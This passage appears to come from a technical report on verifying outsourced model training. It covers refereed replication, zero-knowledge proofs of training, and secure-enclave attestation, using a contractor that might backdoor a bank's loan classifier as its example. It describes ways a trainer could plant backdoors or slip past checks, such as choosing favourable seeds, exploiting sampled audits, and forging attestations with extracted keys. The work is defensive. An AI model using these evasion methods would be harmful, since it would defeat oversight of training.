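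Yao and colleagues consider targeted cheating unprofitable because it would cost the provider far more than the fee for the job. Their calculation leaves out any profit from the cheating itself, so it doesn't cover a contractor who sells the backdoor to loan applicants.

### What agreement between providers establishes

If the bank specifies the recipe, data and seed, and one of the two providers is honest, refereed delegation establishes five of the six premises. Like full retraining with an exact match, it establishes the premises about recipe, data, additions and delivery. The fifth holds because the bank chose the seed. The sixth, that the recipe and data are good, remains open because two honest providers would also agree if the data were poisoned.

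The bank has to give precise instructions, because honest results will differ if the providers decide when to stop or how to order the data. The method of Jia and colleagues tolerates different shuffles of the data, but the bank should still fix the seed. Otherwise a provider could try many seeds and keep its favourite result, and the distances between models wouldn't reveal it.

A contractor that brings its own recipe would have to show it to a second provider, which may be a competitor. For ready-made weights, a second run is possible only if the publisher released the data, the recipe and the seed.

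A second provider is also more useful if it is independent of the first. If each provider has a separate 1% chance of tampering, both will tamper in only 0.01% of jobs. But Arun and colleagues warn that providers may share a weakness, for example by renting machines in the same data centre. If an attacker can corrupt both at once in 0.1% of jobs, the risk of both tampering is about ten times as high. The bank is therefore safest with providers that have different owners, software and hardware, but their results are also the hardest to match exactly.

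## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof of training* is a cryptographic way to check a training run without having a second provider repeat it. The trainer proves that it carried out a stated computation on data and weights it has committed to, and the verifier learns nothing else about them. This is useful when a contractor won't let a competitor repeat its run because its training method is secret, or when a bank doesn't want to send its customers' loan records to a second company.

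Most of these proofs are also *succinct*, meaning they are short and checking them is much faster than repeating the computation. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that people often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is only succinct. A bank that supplied the data and the recipe and receives the weights needs only a succinct proof, because the contractor has nothing to hide from it. A contractor that wants to keep its own recipe or data secret needs the proof to be zero-knowledge as well.

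### One training step as a list of equations

Take a model with a single weight, $w = 2$, which multiplies its input by that weight. One training example has the input $x = 3$ and the correct answer $y = 5$. The prediction is $p = 6$, the error is $e = 1$, and if the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is $g = 3$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is $w' = 1.7$. The whole step amounts to four equations:

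$$p - wx = 0, \qquad e - p + y = 0, \qquad g - ex = 0, \qquad w' - w + 0.1\,g = 0$$

The trainer commits to the seven numbers and proves that they satisfy all four equations. The list of equations has to be complete, because if a programmer forgot the third one, the trainer could use any gradient and the proof would still pass.

A real network produces billions of such equations. To check them all at once, the verifier picks random multipliers, multiplies each left-hand side by one of them, and asks for the total. The total is zero if every equation holds and almost certainly nonzero if any equation fails. The verifier then has to check only one claim about a very long sum, and the *sumcheck protocol* can shrink such a claim quickly.

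Suppose the trainer claims that four committed numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, add up to 17. It sends the verifier the line $8 + X$, which gives the sum of the first two numbers at $X = 0$ and the sum of the last two at $X = 1$. The verifier confirms that $8 + 9 = 17$ and picks a random point, say $X = 4$, where the line equals 12. The trainer then evaluates two more lines at $X = 4$. The line that goes from 3 at $X = 0$ to 2 at $X = 1$ reaches $-1$, and the line that goes from 5 to 7 reaches 13. The claim about four numbers is now a claim that two numbers, $-1$ and 13, add up to 12. Another round leaves a claim about a single number, which the trainer can prove from its commitment.

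A trainer that falsely claimed a total of 18 would have to send a line that differs from the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so the lie goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the verifier picks from about $2^{255}$ points. Each round halves the list, so a sum of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds.

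Some operations, such as square roots, don't reduce to a few multiplications. For these, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Liang and colleagues have the verifier compute the table, because a trainer able to choose it could change the function.

The trainer keeps the numbers secret by mixing random values into its commitments and into the lines it sends. Without the random values, someone could use a commitment to confirm a guess about a row of weights, as with guessable loan decisions. The trainer can also replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of the messages so far, so that it can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

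### Whole numbers instead of floating point

The shortcuts above rearrange sums, but a GPU's rounding depends on the order of addition, so they would reject an honest trainer. Proof systems avoid this by using whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, which wrap around at $p$ like hours on a clock. Addition and multiplication are exact for these numbers, so the order of a sum doesn't change its result.

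The trainer must first convert fractions into whole numbers. If it counts in hundredths, 2 becomes 200 and 3 becomes 300. Their product is 60,000, which it divides by 100 to get 600, the code for 6. The trainer must also prove that no number grew large enough to wrap around, because it could otherwise use the wraparound to fake a result.

This *fixed-point* arithmetic is coarse enough to lose small updates. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) use 14 binary digits after the point by default, so the smallest step is about 0.00006, and an update of less than half that rounds to zero. They recommend 20 digits for some larger models, and report that their method makes a fine-tuned model 2–3% worse on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

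A proof about the whole-number run also doesn't cover an ordinary GPU run with the same data and settings. The two runs would produce different weights, just as replays of ResNet-20 drifted far from the original weights. The bank therefore has to accept the weights from the whole-number run, even if they are slightly worse.

### Chaining the steps

The trainer could produce one proof per step and let the bank check that each starts from the weights where the last one ended. A million steps would then require a million proofs, which *recursion* replaces with one. The proof for step 501 establishes that step 501 is correct and that the trainer holds a valid proof for the first 500 steps. This is feasible because checking a proof is a short computation, which the trainer can write as equations like any other.

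Unlike a spot check, a complete chain checks every step, so a trainer that falsifies even one step in a million can't produce a valid final proof without breaking the cryptography.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents such a chain, called Kaizen. It proves that the trainer obtained a committed model by gradient descent on a committed dataset. The final proof is the same size however long the training run. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) uses recursive proofs for recurrent networks, which process their input one piece at a time.

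### What the main systems prove

Of the several systems here with "training" in their names, some cover a whole training run, some cover a single step, and one covers no training.

*zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) lets a trainer prove that it computed its updates correctly from committed data and starting weights. Because the trainer knows every intermediate value once training ends, it can prove different layers and steps in parallel. *VeriLoRA* (Liao et al., 2026) proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices. Akgül and colleagues prove a complete LoRA run, from a public starting model to the delivered weights.

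| System | What the proof covers | Largest reported model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (Sun and Zhang) | Individual training steps | 200 million weights | Under 1 minute per step | Under 20 kB per step | – |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | The whole run | 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights, mostly frozen | About 250 seconds | – | – |
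| Verifiable fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | The whole fine-tuning run | Language model with small LoRA matrices | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | 4–6 MB | Under 0.2 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | The loss of the final weights on chosen texts | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | 17–20 MB for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights | Under 0.5 seconds |

The VeriLoRA figures come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The zkDL figures come from the first version of zkDL, while *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives a time of tens of seconds for zkDL on a network of 10 million weights.

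Verifying the proofs takes little computation in all of these systems, but producing them is slow. At 22 minutes per step, Kaizen would need more than three years to prove a run of 78,000 steps, the length of the ResNet runs in the proof-of-learning experiments. The fine-tuning system looks far more practical. Its largest training mixture has 200,000 examples, or about 3,000 steps at 64 examples per step, and at the reported speeds the proofs would take 14 to 26 hours.

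But that speed is hard to reconcile with the other results. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds on one GPU to prove a single forward pass, without gradients, on a 512-token text for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. A training step on 64 texts of up to 2,048 tokens involves several hundred times as much work. Akgül and colleagues used more hardware and left most weights frozen, but frozen layers still take part in the forward pass. Their figures would be easier to explain if the base model was small, so they aren't a safe basis for planning to train a large one.

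Liang and colleagues' own times are also totals. They measured each type of operation separately on made-up numbers and added up the results for a full model, so 131 seconds is a projection for a proof they didn't run end to end.

Their system also proves something different from the rest. The trainer commits to its weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the trainer then proves the committed model's loss on them. The commitment has to come first because a trainer that knew the texts could train on them. This works well for a customer who can reach a model only through a provider's servers and wants a trustworthy test score. The bank has the weights and can run the same test itself for almost nothing. In both cases, the test measures accuracy on held-out data, and a backdoored model can also score well on it.

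The bank's classifier may be simple enough for a full proof. Liang and colleagues reran a 2023 protocol by Garg and colleagues that proves the training of a logistic regression, a common model for credit scoring. For a model with about 1,000 weights, the commitment took 62 minutes, the proof 10 minutes and verification 30 seconds, but the proof was 350 megabytes. *ZKBoost* (2026) gives a proof of training for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and often does well on tables of records like the bank's.

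### Proving that the weights are near an optimum

For some simple models, the trainer doesn't have to prove how the run unfolded. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan et al., 2025) proposes a proof that the delivered weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data. This approach applies when the loss is *convex*, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

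A standard fact about such bowls shows why this is possible. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, and $w^*$ is its lowest point, then

$$\|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\lambda}$$

The length of the gradient at the delivered weights therefore limits their distance from the optimum. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the gradient over the whole dataset has length 0.0001, the weights lie within 0.001 of the optimum. Checking this takes one gradient calculation, regardless of the number of training steps.

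The claim is weaker than a proof of the run in one respect, since it doesn't show how the trainer reached those weights. The trainer could even have written them down directly. For the bank, though, it may be more useful. Snoogle's trick of training with 3,000 seeds and keeping a favourable result depends on different seeds leading to different models, but here every acceptable model lies within 0.001 of the same point. If the model's score is a weighted sum of an applicant's details, and those details form a vector with Euclidean norm 10, no choice of seed can move the score by more than 0.01 from the optimal model's score. The same limit applies to anything else Snoogle might hide in the weights.

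Tan and colleagues compare the weights with the optimum for one committed dataset, whereas the interactive proofs of Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues concern the error on the whole population. If someone has poisoned the committed dataset, its optimum is bad too.

The approach doesn't extend to neural networks. Their loss has many low points, so a small gradient proves very little. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed zero-gradient networks that would pass a gradient test perfectly, even with a backdoor.

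### A blueprint for the largest models

A complete proof looks prohibitively expensive for large neural networks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run multiplies its cost by about 500,000. At that rate, the proof for a $1,000 job would cost $500 million. The estimate fits Kaizen's results. If a training step on Kaizen's small network takes a hundredth of a second on a GPU, the 22-minute proof takes 132,000 times as long.

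Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in June 2026 that they expect to add only 2–10% to the trainer's costs. Their main purpose is to let governments check claims about the largest training runs, such as how much computing power a developer used. They save most of the cost by proving small samples of the run:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment to the recipe, the dataset and the starting weights. The recipe stays secret.
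2. The trainer proves one step on examples that the auditor picks at random, which ties the commitment to a computation on real hardware.
3. During training, the trainer publishes hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device on the cables between machines separately hashes the traffic that passes through.
4. After the trainer can no longer change these records, the auditor reveals a random selection of steps and entries. The trainer reruns those steps and proves that the selected entries are correct.

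Without the network device, a trainer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never ran on its machines. The device also counts the steps, so an extra update that required communication between machines would show up in the count. However, it can't detect traffic inside a machine, so it would have nothing to observe for a loan classifier that fits on one machine.

The design also keeps the GPU's floating-point arithmetic. It splits each number into its sign, digits and exponent, all whole numbers, and writes the GPU's rounding rules as equations. Each multiplication and addition together take about 90 equations. The usual shortcuts don't work for this kind of arithmetic, so the verifier samples entries of each matrix instead. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) is part of newer theoretical work on proofs that tolerate rounding, which Peigné-Lefebvre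 and colleagues hope will make the sampling unnecessary.

Nobody has built the system, and only part of the 2–10% overhead has been measured. The largest item, the slowdown from exactly repeatable training, was measured on a model with 7 billion weights. The other items are estimates for a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million. Hashing should add 0.5–1.5%, and storage less than 0.1%, although keeping the weights from just 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. The sampled proofs would add about $326,000, or 0.33%.

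The 500,000-fold figure and the 2–10% figure also measure different things. The blueprint estimates that proving one full step, even with sampling inside the step, would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. At that rate, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. The $326,000 covers proofs of only ten full steps, plus thousands of smaller checks on single operations or layers.

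If 1% of the steps are false, an auditor who samples 1,000 steps has about a 0.004% chance of missing all the false ones. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the same sample has a 1% chance of including it. Full proofs of 1,000 steps would cost $14 million, which is more than the whole 2–10% estimate. Within a step, checking 4,605 entries of a matrix is almost certain to expose an error that affects 1% of the matrix's entries, but has about a 63% chance of missing one that affects one entry in 10,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that the design can't reliably catch a single carefully chosen bad step; it is much better suited to catching a developer that hides half of its training data than to catching a saboteur.

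They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which computes the gradients, in a GPU's own arithmetic for a model with at least a million weights. Kaizen proved the backward pass for a model with ten million weights, but it used whole numbers. If proving it in the GPU's arithmetic is impossible, the design will need rethinking. Two other problems on the critical path are developing a fast, exactly repeatable version of the attention calculation and finding a reliable way to match network traffic with the numbers in the model.

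Faulty hardware is another obstacle. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and an auditor can't tell a single error from tampering. Their first version also leaves out reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and models that send each token to only some of their parts.

### Who chose the seed?

A trainer can rig a run through its random choices and still prove that it computed every step correctly. The proof treats the starting weights as an input. zkDL's commitment, for example, includes them, which prevents Snoogle from swapping them later but not from tampering with them beforehand or picking a favourable seed. Kaizen leaves the number of steps open until the run ends, so Snoogle could also test the friend's application during training and stop as soon as the model approves it.

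The method of Akgül and colleagues comes closer to what the bank needs. It starts from a public model and has two modes. In the first, a public seed determines every batch, so the bank can recompute which examples belong in each one. The bank can supply this seed itself after Snoogle has committed to the data and recipe. In the second, Snoogle draws the batches from a secret seed and proves only that the examples belong to the committed dataset. This mode protects the data better but lets Snoogle choose the seed.

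The blueprint commits the trainer to a seed but doesn't specify who chooses it. The trainer declares the seed in its secret recipe, and the sampled proofs check that the batches follow from it. The auditor has a separate seed, which only selects the steps to examine. A proof that the starting weights came from an honest random generator is still a proposed extension, so for now a trainer could prepare special starting weights and commit to them.

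The missing part is simple in principle. The trainer commits to a secret random number, the bank replies with its own, and the sum of the two becomes the seed. Neither side controls the seed, and the bank never learns it. The proof must then include equations that derive the starting weights and the order of the data from that seed. The two sides must also fix the number of training steps in advance, and the bank must not let the trainer abandon a run and ask for a new seed.

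### The remaining premises

Once the seed is settled, a complete proof of the run establishes that the trainer followed the declared recipe on the declared data and added nothing. If the proof uses exact whole-number arithmetic, the trainer also has no error tolerance in which to hide a substitute batch. Akgül and colleagues, however, allow a small error at each update to cover their approximations, so a trainer could use that error to push the model in the same direction at every step, as it could under proof-of-learning.

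The bank can check delivery by comparing the whole-number weights with the final commitment, and the contractor has to prove any later quantization too.

The commitments of Liang and colleagues are secure only while nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem on a certain elliptic curve, which a large quantum computer could do. Outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 affect this problem. Someone who solved it could forge new proofs. Old commitments would still keep their contents secret, because the random values in them hide the contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

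Zero-knowledge proofs help least with judging whether the data and recipe are acceptable. Ordinarily the bank could filter the training data for poison, but if the contractor keeps the data secret, the bank sees only a commitment. The contractor can still prove selected facts about the data. The method of Akgül and colleagues lets it prove that no more than an agreed number of examples came from a given category, and it could use the blueprint to prove that a public filter flags less than a certain share of the data. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) propose a less computationally intensive proof for fields such as healthcare, which ties a language model to an approved dataset without verifying the whole training process. But a proof about categories is only as reliable as the labels, and Snoogle could label 250 poisoned records as ordinary loans. To rule that out, someone the bank trusts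 has to inspect the records.

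## Secure enclaves and hardware attestation

Cryptographic proofs of training are still far too slow for large neural networks, but special hardware can produce evidence with much less computation. Many server processors can run a program in a *secure enclave* (also called a trusted execution environment), an area that the machine's operator can't inspect or interfere with. The processor can also sign a statement, called a *remote attestation*, about which program is running there. Unlike a claim signed by Snoogle, an attestation is signed with a key that Snoogle isn't supposed to have. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves separate the party that runs the chip, such as a cloud company, from the party that secures it, such as Intel, and the party that controls the data.

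### From start-up to signature

Some enclaves, such as Intel's SGX enclaves, protect a single program. Newer server chips can protect a whole *confidential virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so developers don't have to rewrite their software. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with TDX, Intel's version of the technology. Suppose the bank and Snoogle have agreed on a disk image containing an operating system and the training program.

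1. Snoogle's server loads the image. Snoogle controls the software that manages virtual machines, so the bank can't trust anything yet.
2. An Intel component called the TDX module hashes the image as it loads. This hash is the *measurement*. From now on the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps the rest of the server out of it.
3. The program inside asks for a report and may add some data of its own, such as the hash of a result. The processor combines this data with the measurements of the image and of the TDX module. It then adds a *message authentication code*, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key inside the processor.
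4. A small Intel program, the *quoting enclave*, checks the code and signs the report. The signed report is called a *quote*.
5. Snoogle sends the quote to the bank.

The bank must now check that the signature is genuine. According to Intel, a second enclave signs the quoting enclave's key with a key that belongs to that particular chip, and Intel certifies the chip's key. The bank follows this chain up to its own copy of Intel's root certificate. It also checks the lists of revoked certificates, whose format Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines.

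If the chain is valid, the bank compares the measurement with the hash of the agreed image. If Snoogle had edited the program to favour one dealer's customers, the hashes would differ. Snoogle might also resend an old quote, so the bank sends it a fresh random number beforehand and checks that the quote contains that number.

The bank can use a matching measurement to confirm which image started, but not whether the image is trustworthy. To check that, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces this exact image, which isn't always possible. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Google publishes the start-up firmware of its confidential virtual machines but not the source code, and that outsiders can't rebuild the firmware. A customer can therefore confirm that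 it got Google's firmware but can't easily check what the firmware does.

### Adding a GPU

An enclave on an ordinary processor is too slow for most training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that training language models entirely inside such an enclave took 8 to 9.2 times as long as on GPUs.

NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its GPUs, starting with the H100 generation. The company has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of the design by observing how the software and the GPU communicate (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, its firmware components check one another's signatures before they run. The GPU then derives a signing key from its built-in secret and its firmware, and uses it to sign a report containing 64 measurements.

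Software inside the confidential virtual machine checks this report much as the bank checks a quote. It follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root, checks that none have been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a tampered driver could supply a false one. The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on secret keys and encrypt the data they exchange, because it passes through parts of the server that Snoogle controls.

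Gu and colleagues found that the protection was strong but incomplete. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the GPU's control fields returned only zeros to a program on the host. Another 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what most control fields do. Some of the information accompanying commands to the GPU was also unencrypted. An attacker who controlled the host couldn't change the commands but might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them, which could partly undermine the integrity of the computation. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting this information too. They couldn't determine whether the data path of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running computations on its GPUs, is secure, because important parts of it are closed.

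### A genuine program can read the wrong data

The quote described so far covers the image at start-up. A training program then spends hours reading data and settings from a disk that Snoogle controls. If Snoogle deletes the 2,000 loans on which the dealer's customers defaulted, the quote is still valid because the program is still the agreed one.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to *static attestation*, which covers the software as it was at the start. The paper studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, every organisation trains on its own data and sends updates to a central party, which combines them and sends back a new version. A participant could start the correct program and then skip the agreed cleaning of its data in one round. A start-up quote would hardly reveal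 this, because it typically covers the code but not the data, which may not exist yet. To connect such a quote with the final model, an auditor would have to repeat the training.

Guo and colleagues instead have the hardware sign a record of each data transformation, with hashes of the input, the code and the output. The output hash of one step is the input hash of the next, so the records form a graph from the original data to the final model. An auditor can use the graph to check whether any data entered training without passing through the cleaning code.

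Their second objection is that existing attestation depends on secrecy. The signing keys sit in enclave memory, so anyone who can read that memory can forge attestations. Guo and colleagues propose *exclaves*, which protect a computation from interference but don't try to keep it secret. Only separate hardware can use the signing keys, and no software can access them, so an operator could read everything in the exclave and still be unable to forge a record. The full design requires small changes to proprietary hardware. They tested a somewhat weaker version on existing AMD chips, where it reduced training throughput by less than 12%.

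### What PAL\*M measures

PAL\*M, built by Chantasantitam and colleagues, attests individual operations on large language models, such as training, fine-tuning and quantization. Its forerunner, Laminator, built by some of the same researchers, ran a whole job inside one SGX enclave and put hashes of the data, the process and the resulting model into the quote. This worked for classifiers on an ordinary processor and might suit the bank, whose classifier could be small enough. Language models need GPUs, and their training data often doesn't fit into protected memory.

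For a training run, PAL\*M puts the following into the report that the processor signs:

$$\text{operation},\ \text{challenge},\ H(\text{settings}),\ H(\text{architecture}),\ H(\text{tokenizer}),\ H_D(\text{data}),\ H(\text{weights}),\ \text{GPU report}$$

Here $H$ is an ordinary hash, $H_D$ is a hash for datasets, and the tokenizer splits text into tokens. The challenge shows that the report is fresh. The program measures its inputs only after they are in protected memory, where Snoogle can't change them, and it hashes the weights when training ends. The bank can then check the data hash against its own dataset, the settings against the contract, and the weight hash against the file it received.

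If the dataset fits into protected memory, the program loads it and hashes it once. Otherwise the data stays on disk, and the program fetches records as it needs them. PAL\*M hashes each of these records as it arrives, because if the program hashed the file beforehand, Snoogle could swap records between the hashing and the training. But training reads records in random order, so chaining the hashes together would give a different result for each order.

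A *multiset hash* solves this by multiplying, since the order of the factors doesn't affect a product:

$$\mathrm{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b} h(b)^{M_b} \bmod q$$

Here $h(b)$ is a number computed from record $b$, $M_b$ is how often that record occurs, and $q$ is a large prime. For example, suppose $q = 101$ and three loan records have the numbers 5, 7 and 12. Their product in any order is 420, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 101. If Snoogle replaces the second record with one whose number is 8, the remainder is 76. If it instead leaves out the third record, the remainder is 35.

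With this alone, Snoogle could still control the order of training by returning record 8 when the program asks for record 3, and vice versa. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the position the program asked for, so a swap changes the result. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For other cases, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which requires more work per record.

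The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime and relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone who could solve that problem at this size might be able to construct a false dataset with the right hash.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on an Intel server with one H100. The added time, as a share of the total, was:

| Operation | Tested on | Data in protected memory | Data on disk |
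|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | Three models, 3.8 to 8 billion | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Multiple-choice test | The same three models | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Preparing the data | Part of a book collection | 0.4% | 37.6% |

Quantizing the 8-billion-weight model needed no dataset and added 4.8% overhead, while a 50-question chat session added 3.8% to 11.4%. The paper's summary reports overhead under 11% for common operations, slightly below the highest of these results.

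In PAL\*M, hashing a record from disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds, whatever the program does with it afterwards. GPT-2 needed 43 milliseconds to train on each record, so hashing made little difference. Preparing a record takes only about 4 milliseconds, so hashing slows that step considerably, but a customer can reuse the attested result in later runs. These figures compare PAL\*M with the same confidential machine without it, so they exclude the overhead of confidential mode itself.

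The attestations can also form a chain. One links the raw data to the prepared data, the next links the prepared data to the weights, and a third links those weights to a quantized version, so the bank can accept a quantized file too.

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches a simplified model of a protocol for possible attacks. They confirmed that someone who controls the server's software and network can't forge or replay an attestation. They assumed that the processor, the quoting enclave and the GPU work as intended and keep their keys secret.

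### Training on several GPUs

Larger models need more than one GPU, but PAL\*M leaves training across several machines to future work. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues used supported confidential mode for only one GPU at a time. Ge and colleagues write that full support is available only on the newest platforms, such as NVIDIA's B200, and that encrypted transfers slow training considerably on the H100 and H200.

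Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight B200s. Training two models with about 41 and 43 billion weights took 10–13% longer when the GPUs computed with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, training the first model took 24% longer. The delay came entirely from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs. The paper's main result is an overhead of 1–3% for inference (running a finished model) with well-configured software. With standard inference software, the overhead was 30–40%.

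If the overheads of confidential mode and of hashing data from disk simply compounded, a $1,000 training job would cost about $1,200, much less than paying for a second full run. But the measurements cover a single server, and training Olmo 3 took 1,024 GPUs. In confidential mode, GPUs in different servers can't exchange data directly, so the data has to pass through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the overhead this adds, but they expect a new standard for attaching devices to enclaves to eventually make direct exchange possible. They also assumed the hardware was secure and measured only the overhead of using it.

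*SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) spreads training over several enclaves. It splits the data and weights into shares, and no machine may store a share until the system has attested every participating enclave. The enclave hardware adds 8.3% to the running time, but the prototype processes at most about nine training examples per second.

A trainer with older GPUs could use the method of Ge and colleagues. An enclave on the CPU holds the weights and the random numbers and applies every update, while unprotected GPUs compute the gradients. The enclave recomputes a random sample of the gradients to check them. This adds 4.4–14.9% to training time. Ge and colleagues designed the method to prove that a trainer added as much privacy-protecting noise as it had promised, since a trainer may be tempted to use less noise to get a more accurate model.

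Because the enclave checks only a sample, it has the usual weaknesses of spot checks. Ge and colleagues limit the running total of differences the enclave finds, to stop a trainer from exploiting the tolerance for rounding differences. They found that tampering with fewer than 50 steps hardly improved the model, but that threshold comes from tests with trainers who wanted better accuracy. Souly and colleagues installed a simple backdoor with five poisoned steps, though without the added noise, which might make a backdoor harder to learn.

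### When the trainer owns the machine

PAL\*M's threat model excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory or swapping the GPU. That is reasonable if the attacker has only remote access, but a contractor who trains the model on its own server has physical access to the hardware.

In *TEE.fail*, an attack disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The servers were fully up to date, and Intel's checks gave them the highest level of trust. With an extracted key, the team could sign attestations for software that ran without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own, while a language-model application ran outside any enclave.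 The attack also extracted secrets from confidential virtual machines on AMD's newest server chips.

Memory encryption failed to protect data from someone with physical possession of the machine, contrary to what had been assumed. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to Intel's move of enclaves from PCs to servers, when it weakened the encryption so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. SecurityWeek reported that two similar attacks published shortly before had worked only on an older type of memory.

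The bank can't tell a forged quote from a genuine one. Snoogle could forge a quote listing the agreed program, the complete dataset, the bank's seed and the hash of a backdoored classifier, and the signature would be valid. The formal analysis of PAL\*M wouldn't rule this out, because it assumes the keys are secret. The equipment for extracting a key costs a hundredth of what Snoogle's backdoor is worth, and Snoogle could keep using the key to forge quotes for other customers until Intel found out and revoked it.

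Exclaves might prevent this failure, because reading their memory doesn't reveal a signing key. But they still depend on hardware that stops the operator from changing the memory. Chuang and colleagues report that the move to servers also removed memory's protection against tampering, so an exclave on such a chip might still be vulnerable to the chip's owner.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for the attack. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025), Intel lists three recent generations of Xeon server processors and states that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same position. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, and they call for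 research into secure memory encryption that works at server scale.

Some systems still promise protection from the hardware's owner. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) describe a working service that rents out the machines of anonymous providers. Two of its designers work at Intel. The paper, dated nine months after TEE.fail, grants the attacker "full physical control of the host machine" but assumes the attacker can't forge attestation signatures. The service repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes and ties each virtual machine to the provider's network address, but neither measure stops a provider who has extracted the attestation key. The design is meant to defend against a provider who controls the machine's software, and it leaves out the physical attack that Intel also excludes.

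### When the trainer rents it

If Snoogle rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company, it controls the software but has no physical access to the hardware, so a physical attack would require help from someone inside the data centre. The Ritual developer writes that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, and considers it reasonable to rely on this security for most purposes. The bank has to trust the cloud company as well as Intel and NVIDIA, but these companies have far more to lose than Snoogle and nothing to gain from the loan classifier.

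The bank still needs evidence that the training took place in that data centre. An ordinary Intel quote shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is. Snoogle could claim to have rented from Google and send a forged quote from a server in its own office.

The large clouds handle this differently. According to the essay, quotes from Google's standard confidential virtual machines carry no Google signature tying the hardware to its data centres, so anyone who runs the published firmware on their own Intel server gets a quote that looks the same. Google's managed service, Confidential Space, adds a signed token but accepts only programs packaged as containers. Microsoft's Azure supplies a certificate showing that the machine is in its cloud, but Intel's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's own software, which in turn measures the customer's system. Amazon's Nitro puts everything in one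 document signed by Amazon, but it doesn't encrypt memory, so the customer relies on Amazon completely.

Intel is working on a common solution. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Internet-Draft from July, defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. The bank could then reject any quote from a machine that its chosen cloud doesn't own. If a statement named Snoogle as the owner, the bank would know not to rely on the enclave. The tools are at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced a first version that reads out the machines' identities, which is one step in creating such statements.

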